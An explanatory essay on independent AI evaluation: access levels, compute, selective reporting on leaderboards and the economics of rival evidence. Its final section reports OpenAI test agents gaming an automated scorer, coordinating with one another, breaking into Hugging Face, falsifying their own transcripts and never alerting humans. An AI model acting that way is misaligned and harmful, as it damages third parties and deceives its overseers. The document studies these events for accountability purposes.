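# Mandated access to models and compute for independent AI evaluators

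## Who evaluates AI models and what they need to do it

Mandated access for AI evaluators is regulation that requires companies to open their artificial intelligence models to outside testers. Related policies give those testers publicly funded computing power. An AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, is a program that learns its behaviour from large amounts of data rather than following rules written by a programmer. Nobody can tell how a model will behave by reading its code, so people learn what it does mostly by testing it. The company that builds the model, its developer, usually decides who may test it before release, how closely and on what terms.

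### Evaluations and audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an evaluation broadly, as any activity that measures, characterises or analyses the properties of AI systems or of the organisations that run them. Most evaluations start from a simple question, such as whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice.

Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai put that question to ChatGPT Health, a consumer feature that OpenAI launched on 7 January 2026. They began testing two days later. For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 clinical scenarios, each in two versions. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added laboratory values or examination findings. They then varied the patient's race and sex, any obstacles to getting care, and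 whether the patient passed on misleading remarks such as a friend's reassurance. With 16 variants of each of the 60 vignettes, they collected 960 answers. They instructed the chatbot to choose one of four levels of urgency, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department now. Three physicians independently set the correct level from clinical guidelines.

In 33 of 64 answers about clear emergencies (52%), the chatbot advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department. The 64 answers came from only four vignettes, covering an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). In a supplementary set of textbook emergencies, such as stroke and anaphylaxis, it missed none.

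Brundage and colleagues describe an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. An auditor might check, for example, the claim in OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) that the share of ChatGPT's health responses with at least one flagged factual problem fell by 71% over two months. The auditor would want to know how the company's monitors flag a problem, how many they miss and whether the mix of conversations changed over that period, and could not find this out by questioning the chatbot.

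Despite these definitions, people often use "audit", "evaluation", "assurance" and "red-teaming" (attacking a system to find its faults) interchangeably, according to *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American non-profit. Many studies described as audits consist entirely of tests on a model.

### Three levels of access

How much a tester can find out about a model depends on how much of it the developer exposes. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) uses three terms from software testing to describe these levels of access.

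With black-box access, the tester writes inputs and sees only the outputs. That is enough to run a set of test questions, try attacks by hand, or have a program search for bad answers by trial and error. The Mount Sinai group's black-box access was fairly restrictive, because they used the public web page and could not change settings such as temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are. A developer can offer more without showing the model's internals. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists access before release, versions without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, and the option of switching off safety filters. With these, a tester can tell whether a model cannot do something or is refusing to.

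The weakness of black-box testing is that testers can try only a small fraction of the possible inputs, so the result depends partly on which ones they pick. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, a reply to the Mount Sinai study, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) in Australia found that the failure rate can depend on the format of the test. They gave five other models their own asthma case. Three of the models recommended emergency care in all 25 of their free-text answers, but when they had to reply with a single letter, they chose the emergency option 4, 6 and 0 times out of 25. On the original study's four emergency vignettes, free text produced more failures. Six models rated the case as too mild 17% of the time under the original prompt, and 50% of the time when they answered a patient-style message in free text. In all of those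 free-text failures, the model advised seeing a doctor the same day, which the scoring counted as one level too low.

Grey-box access adds some internal signals, most commonly the probability that the model assigns to each possible next word. In the asthma case, a tester could use these probabilities to see how close the model came to choosing the emergency option. A black-box tester would have to estimate this by asking the same question many times and counting how often the model chose that option.

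White-box access exposes the whole model: its weights (the numbers set by training), its activations (the values it computes while processing an input) and its gradients (how a small change in an input or a weight would alter the output). A tester can use gradients to calculate which change of wording is most likely to produce a bad answer. The tester can also fine-tune the model (train it a little further) to bring out abilities that ordinary prompts don't reveal, or examine its internal workings to find the cause of an error. Fraile Navarro and colleagues describe an analysis of internal workings on the triage vignettes, using small models with published weights. Internal features associated with medicine were active while the model processed the patient's story, whichever answer format followed, but inactive when it chose a letter as its answer. Outsiders cannot repeat this analysis on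 ChatGPT Health because OpenAI keeps the weights private.

Researchers draw the boundaries between the levels differently. Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning on a tester's own data as grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues group fine-tuning with white-box methods. Deeper access also carries more risk for the developer. Word probabilities alone can reveal details of a model's architecture, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. Casper and colleagues therefore describe an intermediate option called "de facto white-box" access, in which testers run any analysis they like through an interface that prevents them from copying the weights.

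The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration says the access an evaluator needs depends on the question. Its *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024) notes that inputs and outputs may be enough to find unlawful discrimination, but judging the damage from malicious use of an advanced model may take far more access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Few outsiders get more than that. At the start of 2026, Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users.

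### What else an evaluator needs

Evaluators can own or rent compute, the processing power needed to run tests, or receive it as credits. The Mount Sinai team needed almost none of their own because OpenAI's machines produced the answers, but white-box work requires processors that can run the model. The cost of an evaluation therefore depends on the method. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) reports that private companies now use far more compute for AI than researchers outside industry can get. It also cites conflicting findings on how much this matters. One study found that most academics did not regard compute as their main constraint, while others found that the gap keeps academics out of research on the most advanced models.

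Good test data can be harder to obtain than processors. For *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a test of how often AI systems give harmful medical recommendations, 29 board-certified physicians produced 12,747 annotations on 100 clinical cases and their variants. Test data also become less useful if the questions and answers reach the web, because a later model may be trained on them and its score will then partly reflect memorization. Evaluators can keep their questions private, but they have to send them to the developer's servers to run the test. Brundage and colleagues report that companies often decline to promise not to train on the questions.

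Evaluators have little time in most pre-release evaluations. Outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week each. Under the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find obvious faults but cannot design new tests or repeat the ones that failed.

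After release, models are hard to evaluate because they keep changing. OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded to another study of its medical advice by saying that the researchers had tested an older version and that the company had since corrected some of the problems. Outsiders can check such a claim only if the old version is still available to compare with the new one.

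Documents help an evaluator decide where to look. Casper and colleagues use the term "outside-the-box" access for material about a model rather than the model itself: training data, source code, records of how the developer built it, and the results of internal tests. Sometimes a developer gives an assurance instead of documents. For example, OpenAI once assured METR, a non-profit evaluator, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results.

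Outsiders who test a public product also need some protection from the company that sells it. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that leading developers' terms of service prohibited independent research into most sensitive flaws, and that companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning or any chance to appeal. A lawsuit is the more serious threat, but losing an account can end a project. According to the paper, some researchers respond to these risks by choosing less sensitive subjects or sharing their findings only with close contacts.

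Finally, evaluators need the freedom to publish. Those who receive non-public access generally sign a confidential, individually negotiated contract that may restrict what they can disclose. Some secrecy is justified, since a full account of how to get around a safeguard would help people who want to misuse the model. But the same clauses can also keep embarrassing results from the public.

### Who controls the test

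Bogen judges an assessment's independence by who decides which systems it covers, what questions assessors may ask, and whether the findings are made public. The breakdown below adds who pays, and shows how developers and outsiders now divide the work.

| Who runs the test | Who sets its scope | Who pays | Who decides on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | The developer | The developer | The developer |
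| Outsiders whom the developer invites or pays | Both sides, by negotiation | The developer, charitable funders or a government | Both sides, by contract |
| Outsiders using the public product | The outsiders, within what the product allows | The outsiders and their funders | The outsiders |

Developers do most of the testing of unreleased models, and can test at a scale few others approach. OpenAI draws on more than 260 physicians in 60 countries, who have reviewed over 700,000 example responses. It also measures errors in real health conversations, which amount to billions of messages a week. The Mount Sinai study relied on three physicians to set its correct answers.

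Developers invite a small group of outside evaluators, including non-profits such as METR and Apollo Research and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. Brundage and colleagues put the field's dedicated safety staff at a few hundred people, with 21 to 50 at METR and over 100 technical staff at the UK institute, which has £66 million a year in funding. Some evaluators work temporarily inside the developer as embedded evaluators, with access close to an employee's. Developers take part voluntarily and have considerable influence over the timing, scope and publication of the work. Evaluators that want access to a developer's next model also have a reason to stay on good terms with it.

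In market-based evaluation, developers test their own models, or choose, invite or pay outsiders to do so, and have no legal duty to give anyone else access. In independent evaluation, the evaluators choose their methods, interpret the results and publish without the developer's control. Most independent evaluation today uses the public product, so the evaluators with the most freedom tend to have the most limited access. Legislators have begun to provide for another kind of assessor, the independent verification organisation (IVO), which a government licenses or designates to assess AI systems against stated requirements.

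### What a critic may lack

The balance of contestation is the extent to which critics can match a developer in producing evidence about a model and getting that evidence considered. The term is descriptive and has no established measure. Critics often have less money, compute and access than the developer. They may be, for example, a university group, charity, journalist, small firm, affected community or poorer country's institute. A critic may lack the means to produce evidence, permission to publish it, or someone obliged to consider it, and fixing one of these problems does not fix the others.

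The dispute over ChatGPT Health involved two groups of independent evaluators, a Mount Sinai group and Fraile Navarro and colleagues. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test the product itself because OpenAI did not offer it in their region. They tested other models and took their figures for ChatGPT Health from data the Mount Sinai group had released. Permission to publish was not an obstacle for either group, because neither had signed a contract with OpenAI for special access.

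But nobody had to act on what they found. OpenAI replied through the press. A spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study's design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold", and Medical Economics reported the company's explanation that it had built the product for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues provide some support for this objection. They found that in 60% of the free-text answers to the emergency vignettes, the advice to seek more urgent care depended on something the patient was to check or report. A test that stops after one message cannot assess the rest of the conversation. Records of real conversations would be the best evidence on whether the objection is right, and OpenAI holds them. Reuel and colleagues knew of no developer that had made such records widely available.

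Governments and developers can support independent evaluation in several ways. An access mandate legally requires a developer to let specified outsiders test a model or inspect material about it. A compute grant gives an evaluator processing power, or the money or credits to obtain it. A safe harbour is a company's promise, or a rule of law, that researchers who test a model in good faith will not be sued or lose their accounts for doing so. Paid participation covers a less-resourced party's costs of preparing evidence and presenting it to a body that must hear it.

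## The arguments for and against public help for the weaker side

The case for giving critics access or compute draws on the courtroom idea that the truth will come out if people with opposing interests each present their best evidence. Economists have built models to find out when this is true. In a typical model, a decision-maker must choose without knowing some important fact, and relies on interested parties who know it or can investigate it. In AI evaluation, the interested parties are the developer and its critics, and the decision-maker may be a regulator, a court or a customer.

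### When rival parties bring out the truth

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, studied parties who can withhold evidence but cannot fake it. They found that a decision-maker who is well informed and suspicious enough may not need competing parties. Suppose a regulator knows that a developer has tested its model, can prove the result and wants approval. The regulator can then treat silence as bad news. A developer with an excellent result will publish it, so the regulator can infer that a silent developer's result is probably less than excellent. A developer with a good result will therefore publish too, and the same reasoning continues down to the worst result, in a process economists call unravelling.

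A regulator that relies on a developer's evidence has to know what evidence could exist and what the developer wants. When the decision-maker is poorly informed or takes statements at face value, competition between the parties generally doesn't solve the problem unless their interests are sufficiently opposed or the decision-maker is trying to serve the parties' own welfare. When interests are opposed, one party gains by revealing whatever another would like to hide, so even a naive decision-maker can end up well informed.

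In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) studied how to get people to search for evidence, which Milgrom and Roberts assumed the parties already had. In a simplified version of their model, a regulator can loosen the rules on a product, tighten them or leave them alone. There may be evidence for loosening and evidence for tightening, and if both turn up, they cancel out and the rules stay as they are. Each search costs K and succeeds with probability x. The regulator cannot see how hard anyone searched, so it pays them according to the resulting decision.

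Suppose the regulator hires one investigator to search for evidence on both sides and pays a fee w only if the rules change. Each side costs K to search, and each search finds evidence with probability x. If the investigator finds evidence on both sides or on neither, the rules stay the same and the regulator pays nothing. The investigator earns 2x(1 − x)w − 2K on average from searching both sides and xw − K from searching one, so they will search both only if x(1 − 2x)w is at least K. When x is 0.4, the fee has to be at least 12.5K, and the regulator expects to pay at least 6K for work that costs 2K. When x is 0.5 or more, no fee is large enough to make the investigator search both sides.

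The regulator could instead hire an advocate for each side and pay each one only if that side wins. Each advocate then searches as long as x(1 − x)w is at least K. When x is 0.4, a fee w of about 4.2K is enough, and the regulator expects to pay 2K in total, which equals the cost of the searches. Partisans can therefore be cheaper investigators than a neutral expert. But both advocates must be able to search, and the regulator must be able to commit in advance to paying by outcome. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2017) single out this commitment assumption in *Investment in concealable information by biased experts*.

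Later models give more reasons to care about who can run tests. In *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, Ravindran and Cui (2020) let each rival run its own independent experiments. They found that when one side's gain is the other's loss, competition reveals everything for most preferences the rivals might have. But Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) showed in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* that if disclosing evidence is costly, each party may disclose less when others are also disclosing, and an additional party can leave the decision-maker worse off. In Che and Kartik's *Opinions as Incentives* (2007), advisers whose opinions differ more from the decision-maker's have more reason to investigate but reveal less of what they find. The decision-maker still does best to pick an adviser who disagrees at least somewhat.

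Several of these conditions fail when the developer controls the model that everyone wants to test.

| Condition | Model that relies on it | What happens when the developer controls the model |
|---|---|---|
| The decision-maker knows what evidence could exist | Milgrom and Roberts, with a single party | The developer need not say how many tests it ran |
| A party with opposed interests has the evidence | Milgrom and Roberts, with rival parties | The developer may be the only one that has it |
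| Each side can investigate | Dewatripont and Tirole; Ravindran and Cui | The developer decides what the other side can test |
| The decision-maker rewards whoever wins the argument | Dewatripont and Tirole | The developer profits from approval, while a university group gains little from a restriction |

Rival companies and people harmed by a model still want its faults known, but public help would have to give them the means and incentive to find those faults. An access mandate lets them investigate, a compute grant lowers the cost of doing so, and paid participation gives them some reward for taking part. Even with all three, the decision-maker wouldn't know how many tests the developer ran but didn't report unless the developer had a separate duty to disclose them.

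### What selective reporting can do to a score

Suppose a developer has 27 equally good variants of a model and tests each once. Every score is the true quality plus a random error, so some variants look better than others by luck. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the highest of the 27 scores will on average exceed the true quality by about two standard deviations (a standard deviation measures the typical size of an error). The developer can publish only that score without saying anything false.

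Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, or 43 counting the site's separate ranking for models that handle images. Visitors to Chatbot Arena type a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into a ranking that companies and journalists follow. It allowed some companies to test unreleased variants and publish only the score they liked best. In the same three months of data, Google had ten private variants and academic laboratories had none.

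Singh and colleagues could not see the private scores, so they could not calculate how much Meta gained. They did prove that picking the best of several noisy scores raises the expected result, and they tried it on the live site. They submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of error of about 20 points. Four other models ranked between the two copies. If the margins are 95% intervals, the standard deviation of the error was about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 22 points too high. (The paper's simulations are less useful, because one passage puts the gain at about 50 points for 20 variants and another at about 100 points for ten.)

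Meta's variants probably differed in quality, so picking the top scorer would also tend to pick a better model. If true quality varied among the variants as much as the errors did, the published score would overstate the winner's quality by about 1.4 standard deviations of error instead of two. Scoring the winner again on fresh votes would remove the overstatement. Singh and colleagues recommended that the site publish every score permanently and limit each company to, for example, three private variants at a time.

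A reader who knew about the 27 variants could subtract the expected overstatement. But the site had not disclosed the practice, so readers did not know how many attempts to allow for. In practice, they were not the well-informed decision-makers that Milgrom and Roberts describe.

Yet a rival did expose the practice. Many of the people who wrote the paper worked at Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on the site, and they disclosed this. They began asking questions when a Cohere model seemed to be getting fewer votes than its competitors' models. Cohere had the motive the theory predicts, but it also had its own models to submit and its own traffic to compare. A critic with the same motive but without these resources would have found the practice much harder to expose.

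### How many runs it takes to see a rare failure

Money matters most when failures are rare. If a model fails once in 1,000 runs on average and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing at least one failure in k runs is 1 − 0.999^k.

| Runs | Chance of seeing at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10% |
| 960 (the number of answers in the Mount Sinai study of ChatGPT Health) | 62% |
| 3,000 | 95% |

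If a model fails about once in 1,000 requests of a given type, an evaluator limited to 100 runs will miss the failure about nine times out of ten, even if they would recognise it on sight. A product that handles a million such requests would fail about 1,000 times. An evaluator who overlooks half the failures they see needs about 6,000 runs for a 95% chance of catching at least one.

Running a model 3,000 times costs little if each run produces a short chatbot answer, but much more if each run is a software project that takes hours. At $10 a run, for example, 3,000 runs cost $30,000, compared with $1,000 for 100 runs, and checking the results costs extra. An evaluator with white-box access may be able to search for the failure directly and need fewer runs, so access can partly substitute for compute.

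Selective reporting widens the gap. A developer that runs 30 batches of 100 can expect about 27 of them to contain no failure. It could accurately report any one of those, and an outsider who can afford only one batch would probably find no failure either.

### Two models of the evaluation market

Two papers from 2026 model the business of evaluation. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) treats a model's score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, as the sum of the model's true quality, a systematic bias and random noise. The noise grows as the benchmark gets worse at distinguishing good models from one another. A question is most useful when it is about as hard as the best models can manage. As models improve, old questions become too easy, and leaked questions lose value sooner, so someone has to keep writing harder ones. Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost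 of doing this rises ever faster because few experts can do it.

They also assume that whoever produces a benchmark receives only part of its value to society. Private producers then spend too little. For instance, if a benchmark's value grew with the square root of the money spent on it, a producer who received half the value would spend a quarter of the ideal amount. They also find that developers have more reason to influence which questions go into a benchmark when more depends on the score.

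These conclusions follow almost directly from the assumptions. Esposito and Zhang list the share of value that producers receive among the things still to be measured. Their evidence is about pay. It comes from micro1, which recruits professionals for AI training and evaluation and so has a commercial interest in the subject. The pay premium for the hardest quarter of tasks was about 28 percentage points higher than for the easiest quarter. That fits the claim that such expertise is scarce but doesn't show how much society gains from it.

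*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of six AI companies, an evaluator, a regulator, funders, news media and 51 groups of customers. Language models made the decisions for the companies, funders and regulator in some runs, and fixed rules did in others. The main measure was the gap between a model's published score and how well it served the customers whose needs the benchmark most closely matched.

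In the runs with language models, switching from public to secret test questions narrowed the gap on 10 of 13 benchmarks and widened it on the other three. One of those three was a clinical benchmark that mainly measured medical knowledge. Its secret version gave more weight to general reasoning, where the simulated companies were stronger, so scores rose while customers were served no better. This result suggests that secrecy can backfire, but Dave and colleagues set the secret weightings by hand and do not claim that any real benchmark behaves this way.

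Dave and colleagues also simulated an evaluator that sold its services to the companies it tested. Companies could pay to submit several times, keep the best score and buy early information about new benchmarks. The gap widened slightly in both language-model runs. Market concentration fell in those two runs but rose on average across 30 sets of rule-based runs, and neither effect is firmly established. The simulation also assumes that picking the best score gives an advantage, so the wider gap partly reflects that assumption. The paper's formula for the advantage, the square root of 2 ln N, gives 2.57 standard deviations for 27 attempts, well above the true average of about two. They describe the simulation as a way to generate hypotheses, and policymakers should not treat it as a forecast.

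### The case for intervention

**Evaluation is a public good.** When one group finds a dangerous fault, everyone who uses the model benefits, including people who did not fund the work, so outsiders have too little reason to look. Stephenson (2011), in *Information Acquisition and Institutional Design*, describes the same problem among government officials, who may gain less from gathering information than society does. He argues that officials do more research when it is less of a burden or when they gain more from the results. For AI critics, this supports compute grants, which reduce the burden, and a duty on regulators to consider the findings, which increases the gain.

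Opponents can accept all of this and still object to funding critics, because a government could run its own evaluation institute, as Britain does, and avoid paying several groups to repeat the same work. Stephenson lists duplicated effort and distorted information among the drawbacks of making researchers compete. But some duplication is useful. In the dispute over ChatGPT Health, a second group found that the format of the test could change the result. A single official evaluator might never have checked this.

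**Payment creates conflicts of interest.** Evaluators already need developers' goodwill to get access, and fees make them more dependent on it. In the comments on *Model access for third-parties*, an online essay from mid-2026, one commenter thought METR had good reason to keep quiet about any special access it received, because AI companies do not want other organisations asking for the same. The commenter wanted access to be as cheap and low-risk as possible for the companies while evaluators were "relying solely on their goodwill". Others objected strongly that evaluators should not make the companies' arguments for them.

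The best reply is that every source of money creates some conflict of interest. Anton Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, points out that many evaluators share charitable funders with the policy groups that campaign for more evaluation. He also thinks evaluators have an incentive to produce dramatic results, because these attract attention and can help developers advertise their models' capabilities. A public funder would have its own preferences. Leicht proposes separating the people who run tests from the people who decide when tests are necessary, with government institutes and civil society groups commissioning the work. This would make evaluators' income depend less on developers' goodwill, though someone would still have to choose the evaluators.

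**Affected people deserve a hearing.** If a model helps decide someone's grades, benefits or medical care, fairness may require that the person can challenge it, even if the challenge turns out to be wrong or produces no better information. In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) studied 43 cases in which people challenged AI systems. The institutions involved often denied responsibility, played down the harm, withheld information or made small concessions to gain time. Some challenges succeeded, such as the British students' campaign against an algorithm that set their A-level grades, but many successes were partial or reversible.

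Pi and colleagues chose well-documented, high-profile cases, so their study cannot show how often institutions resist. They advise challengers to frame disputes in terms of procedural rights and not only as technical disagreements, which gives some support to people who doubt that compute is what critics need. A patient or a student may get more from a right to an explanation and an appeal than from 3,000 test runs. Supporters of compute grants can answer that an appeal is weak if only the developer has evidence to present.

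### The case against

Developers' objections about secrecy, security and free speech depend heavily on what a particular law requires. The four objections below apply to public help in general.

**Government would choose whom to help.** Public money and access are limited, so officials would have to decide which critics qualify. They could favour groups that share their politics or avoid groups that criticise the government's own use of AI. The American fairness doctrine, which required broadcasters to cover contrasting views on public issues, raised a similar worry about officials judging which views counted. Swank (2000), in *Seeking Information*, says that an advantage of public agencies is that policymakers can influence the preferences of the people who supply them with information, but a sceptic would see that influence as a reason for distrust.

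Clear eligibility rules, an independent grant-making body or a lottery among qualified applicants would all reduce officials' discretion but not remove it, since someone has to write the rules. The current arrangement is not neutral either, because developers make most of these choices themselves. The practical question is whether officials under legal constraints would choose evaluators more fairly than the companies being evaluated do.

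**Competition and reputation already discipline developers.** The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, makes this argument against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination in *The Problem With Telling AI What to Think* (2026). It says that if a model's outputs seem biased enough to alienate users, competition will correct this more efficiently than a government mandate. Developers do have strong reasons to avoid public failures, and Cohere's investigation shows that a competitor can scrutinise them.

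The argument works best for faults that customers can see. A user can compare the tone or politics of two chatbots in an afternoon, but cannot notice a failure that occurs once in 1,000 runs, and may not be able to tell good medical advice from bad. Sometimes the person harmed is not the customer, as when an employer buys a system that screens job applicants. Reputation also depends on signals that developers can influence, such as Chatbot Arena, which was one of the best known. Swank concludes that reputation and penalties for lying do not always make interested parties tell the truth.

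**Weak tests give false assurance.** If an under-resourced evaluator runs 100 tests and finds nothing, the public may hear that an independent body has checked the model. But 100 clean runs cannot rule out, with 95% confidence, a failure rate of nearly 3%. Esposito and Zhang warn that a regulator could approve a model based on a worn-out benchmark that poorly measures its real abilities or risks. Giving the test legal force could make matters worse, because developers would have more reason to influence its design.

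The objection about false assurance applies equally to the tests that developers run on themselves. Evaluators can reduce the risk by publishing how many runs they made and what failure rate those runs could have missed. A subsidy that covers 3,000 runs protects against false assurance better than one that covers 100, so the objection is stronger against small, symbolic programmes than against generous ones. Money alone will not help if the questions are bad or the evaluator doesn't know what to look for.

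**Evaluation may displace stronger rules.** Some people who want strict limits on advanced AI believe that evaluation gets in the way. It takes staff and money that could go to campaigning for those limits. It can also shift the burden of proof, because developers may carry on until an outsider shows that a model is dangerous, rather than having to show that it is safe. Leicht, who supports evaluation, worries that policymakers will get used to ignoring alarming results if companies repeatedly release the models anyway. He suggests that evaluations should lead to clear recommendations, ranging from no release to release without limits.

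Supporters reply that strict limits, such as a law against releasing models with some dangerous ability, cannot work unless someone can measure that ability. Legislators may also find such a law easier to pass if qualified evaluators already exist. Access mandates are compatible with either burden of proof. A law could let developers release a model unless outsiders find a problem, or forbid release until outsiders have tested the model and a regulator is satisfied.

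### Which disputes evidence could settle

Several of these disagreements are about facts, and researchers could investigate them.

| Disputed claim | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|
| Private funders pay for too little evaluation | The share of a benchmark's value that its producer recovers through sales, fees or grants |
| Payment by developers biases evaluators | Findings on the same model from evaluators chosen by the developer and evaluators assigned by lot |
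| The market corrects faults without a mandate | Whether developers fix faults or lose customers after outsiders publish them, with separate figures for faults that users cannot see |
| Weak tests create false assurance | Whether regulators and buyers drop other precautions after a clean result |
| Evaluation displaces stronger rules | Whether governments that fund evaluation adopt limits later, or less often, than similar governments that do not |

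The displacement claim would be the hardest to test, because few governments fund evaluation on a large scale and those few differ in many other ways. Payment bias would be easier to test, because a regulator with the power to assign evaluators could run the comparison as an experiment.

Other disagreements are about values. Someone who thinks affected people have a right to be heard will support paying for hearings even if they rarely change a decision. Someone who distrusts official power may reject having public bodies choose the critics, even if this produces better evidence. Two people may agree that 3,000 test runs without a failure make a failure rate above 1 in 1,000 unlikely, but still disagree about whether that is safe enough for release and who should pay for more tests.

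## The Hugging Face breach: an outside investigation on the developer's terms

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share models and datasets. An agent is a model that uses software tools to work through a task by itself. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents hacking problems from a benchmark called ExploitGym, and meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. Many of the problems were impossible, and agents that received one looked for ways to fool the automated scorer, discovered other agents doing the same, and attacked Hugging Face to try to learn how the scorer worked. The attack peaked on 11 July and ended on 13 July.

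The records that could explain the agents' behaviour were on OpenAI's computers, and no outsider could have reached them by testing a public chatbot. California requires developers to report certain critical safety incidents, but the breach fell outside the law's narrow definition (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*). OpenAI chose to let three outside researchers examine the records.

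### Six days at OpenAI

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms in unusual detail. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR. Ryan Greenblatt works for another research group, Redwood Research, and took part under a contract with METR. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and started that evening. Goyal and colleagues summarise the investigation as three researchers, six days and seven questions. METR's account gives the same numbers and adds that the original plan was for only two days.

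The seven questions covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the benchmark contributed to their behaviour. The first six resemble questions that METR had published the day before the agreement, in a proposal for investigating such incidents. OpenAI asked for the seventh, and the answer could move some of the blame from the model to the test. It was still a fair question, because an estimated 30 to 40% of the benchmark's targets were impossible to exploit in the way the instructions required, and the investigators found that impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat.

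The agreement omitted three topics METR had proposed: whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security compromise, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes. The investigators could therefore explain what the agents did, but could not judge whether OpenAI should have prevented it.

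The investigators also could not query the main model, an unreleased research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, accounted for the rest. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the research model after the incident, so its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant nobody could rerun the episode with one condition changed to see which cause mattered most. The investigators worked from records instead, and had to ask OpenAI for each set of data because they could not search its systems.

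On the first visit, the outside investigators began with about 80 transcripts (records of an agent's reasoning and actions) that OpenAI had selected. They asked for more and received about 200, along with a full copy of the agents' message board, which arrived late on the last day. They then proposed a much broader set of data, but offered to go ahead without it if their report could state the limitations. OpenAI accepted the offer because the full set would take a long time to assemble.

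After the second visit, the investigators estimated how much they were missing. They drew 100 messages at random from the board, identified 15 that concerned the attack, and found the transcripts of the agents that had written three of them. The 95% interval for the true share runs from 4% to 48%, so the transcripts probably covered less than half of the activity. OpenAI repeated the check on about 300 messages, put the share at roughly 30%, and invited the investigators back to study about 1,200 transcripts it had selected with a simple search. The agents in this larger set had produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

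The extra data changed the report considerably. The investigators did not learn until their third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. All of the published graphs and most of the analysis are based on data from that visit. OpenAI deserves credit for supplying the data, but the investigators had no right to it. They got it because they could measure how much was missing and OpenAI was willing to provide it.

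### What the investigators found and could publish

About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have wanted mainly to understand the scorer rather than to steal answers. They recognised that the attack was outside their task and sometimes expressed ethical doubts, but these rarely stopped them. The investigators found no agent that tried to alert a human. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had falsified the record of some of its actions, always in small tests.

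OpenAI let METR publish these findings, though they were unwelcome to the company. OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond a general description of the scope and terms. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' private reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the investigators' confidential report. It also removed some context about how it had trained and used the research model. Wijk and colleagues state that, apart from redactions they mention in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. OpenAI commented on several drafts over more than three weeks. On 26 August, the same day as METR's publication, it published its own report, which METR had not seen in advance.

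METR took no payment but still felt pressure to stay on good terms with developers. The investigators write in a footnote that METR's work depends on good relationships with companies, and that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. They say this affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions.

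METR did accept free credits for running OpenAI's models, and used about $400,000 worth in six days. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), far too much for three people to read. OpenAI also raised the limit on how fast they could process text from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. If the average transcript had 5 million tokens, reading all 1,300 transcripts once would take 2.7 hours at the original limit and 16 minutes at the higher one.

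GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack, did most of this reading. The investigators found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. Checking its work with another company's model would have been useful, but it would have meant sending OpenAI's confidential records to a competitor.

### Testing on ordinary terms

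Most outside testers work under much tighter limits. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, published a week after the breach, some testers said they now had days instead of weeks to study a model before release. They often shared one connection to the model with other testers and quickly reached its usage cap. Suppose a cap allows 1,000 runs a day and ten groups share it equally. In five days, each group can make 500 runs, which gives it a 39% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 1,000 runs. A group that had the whole cap to itself could make 5,000 runs and would almost certainly see the failure.

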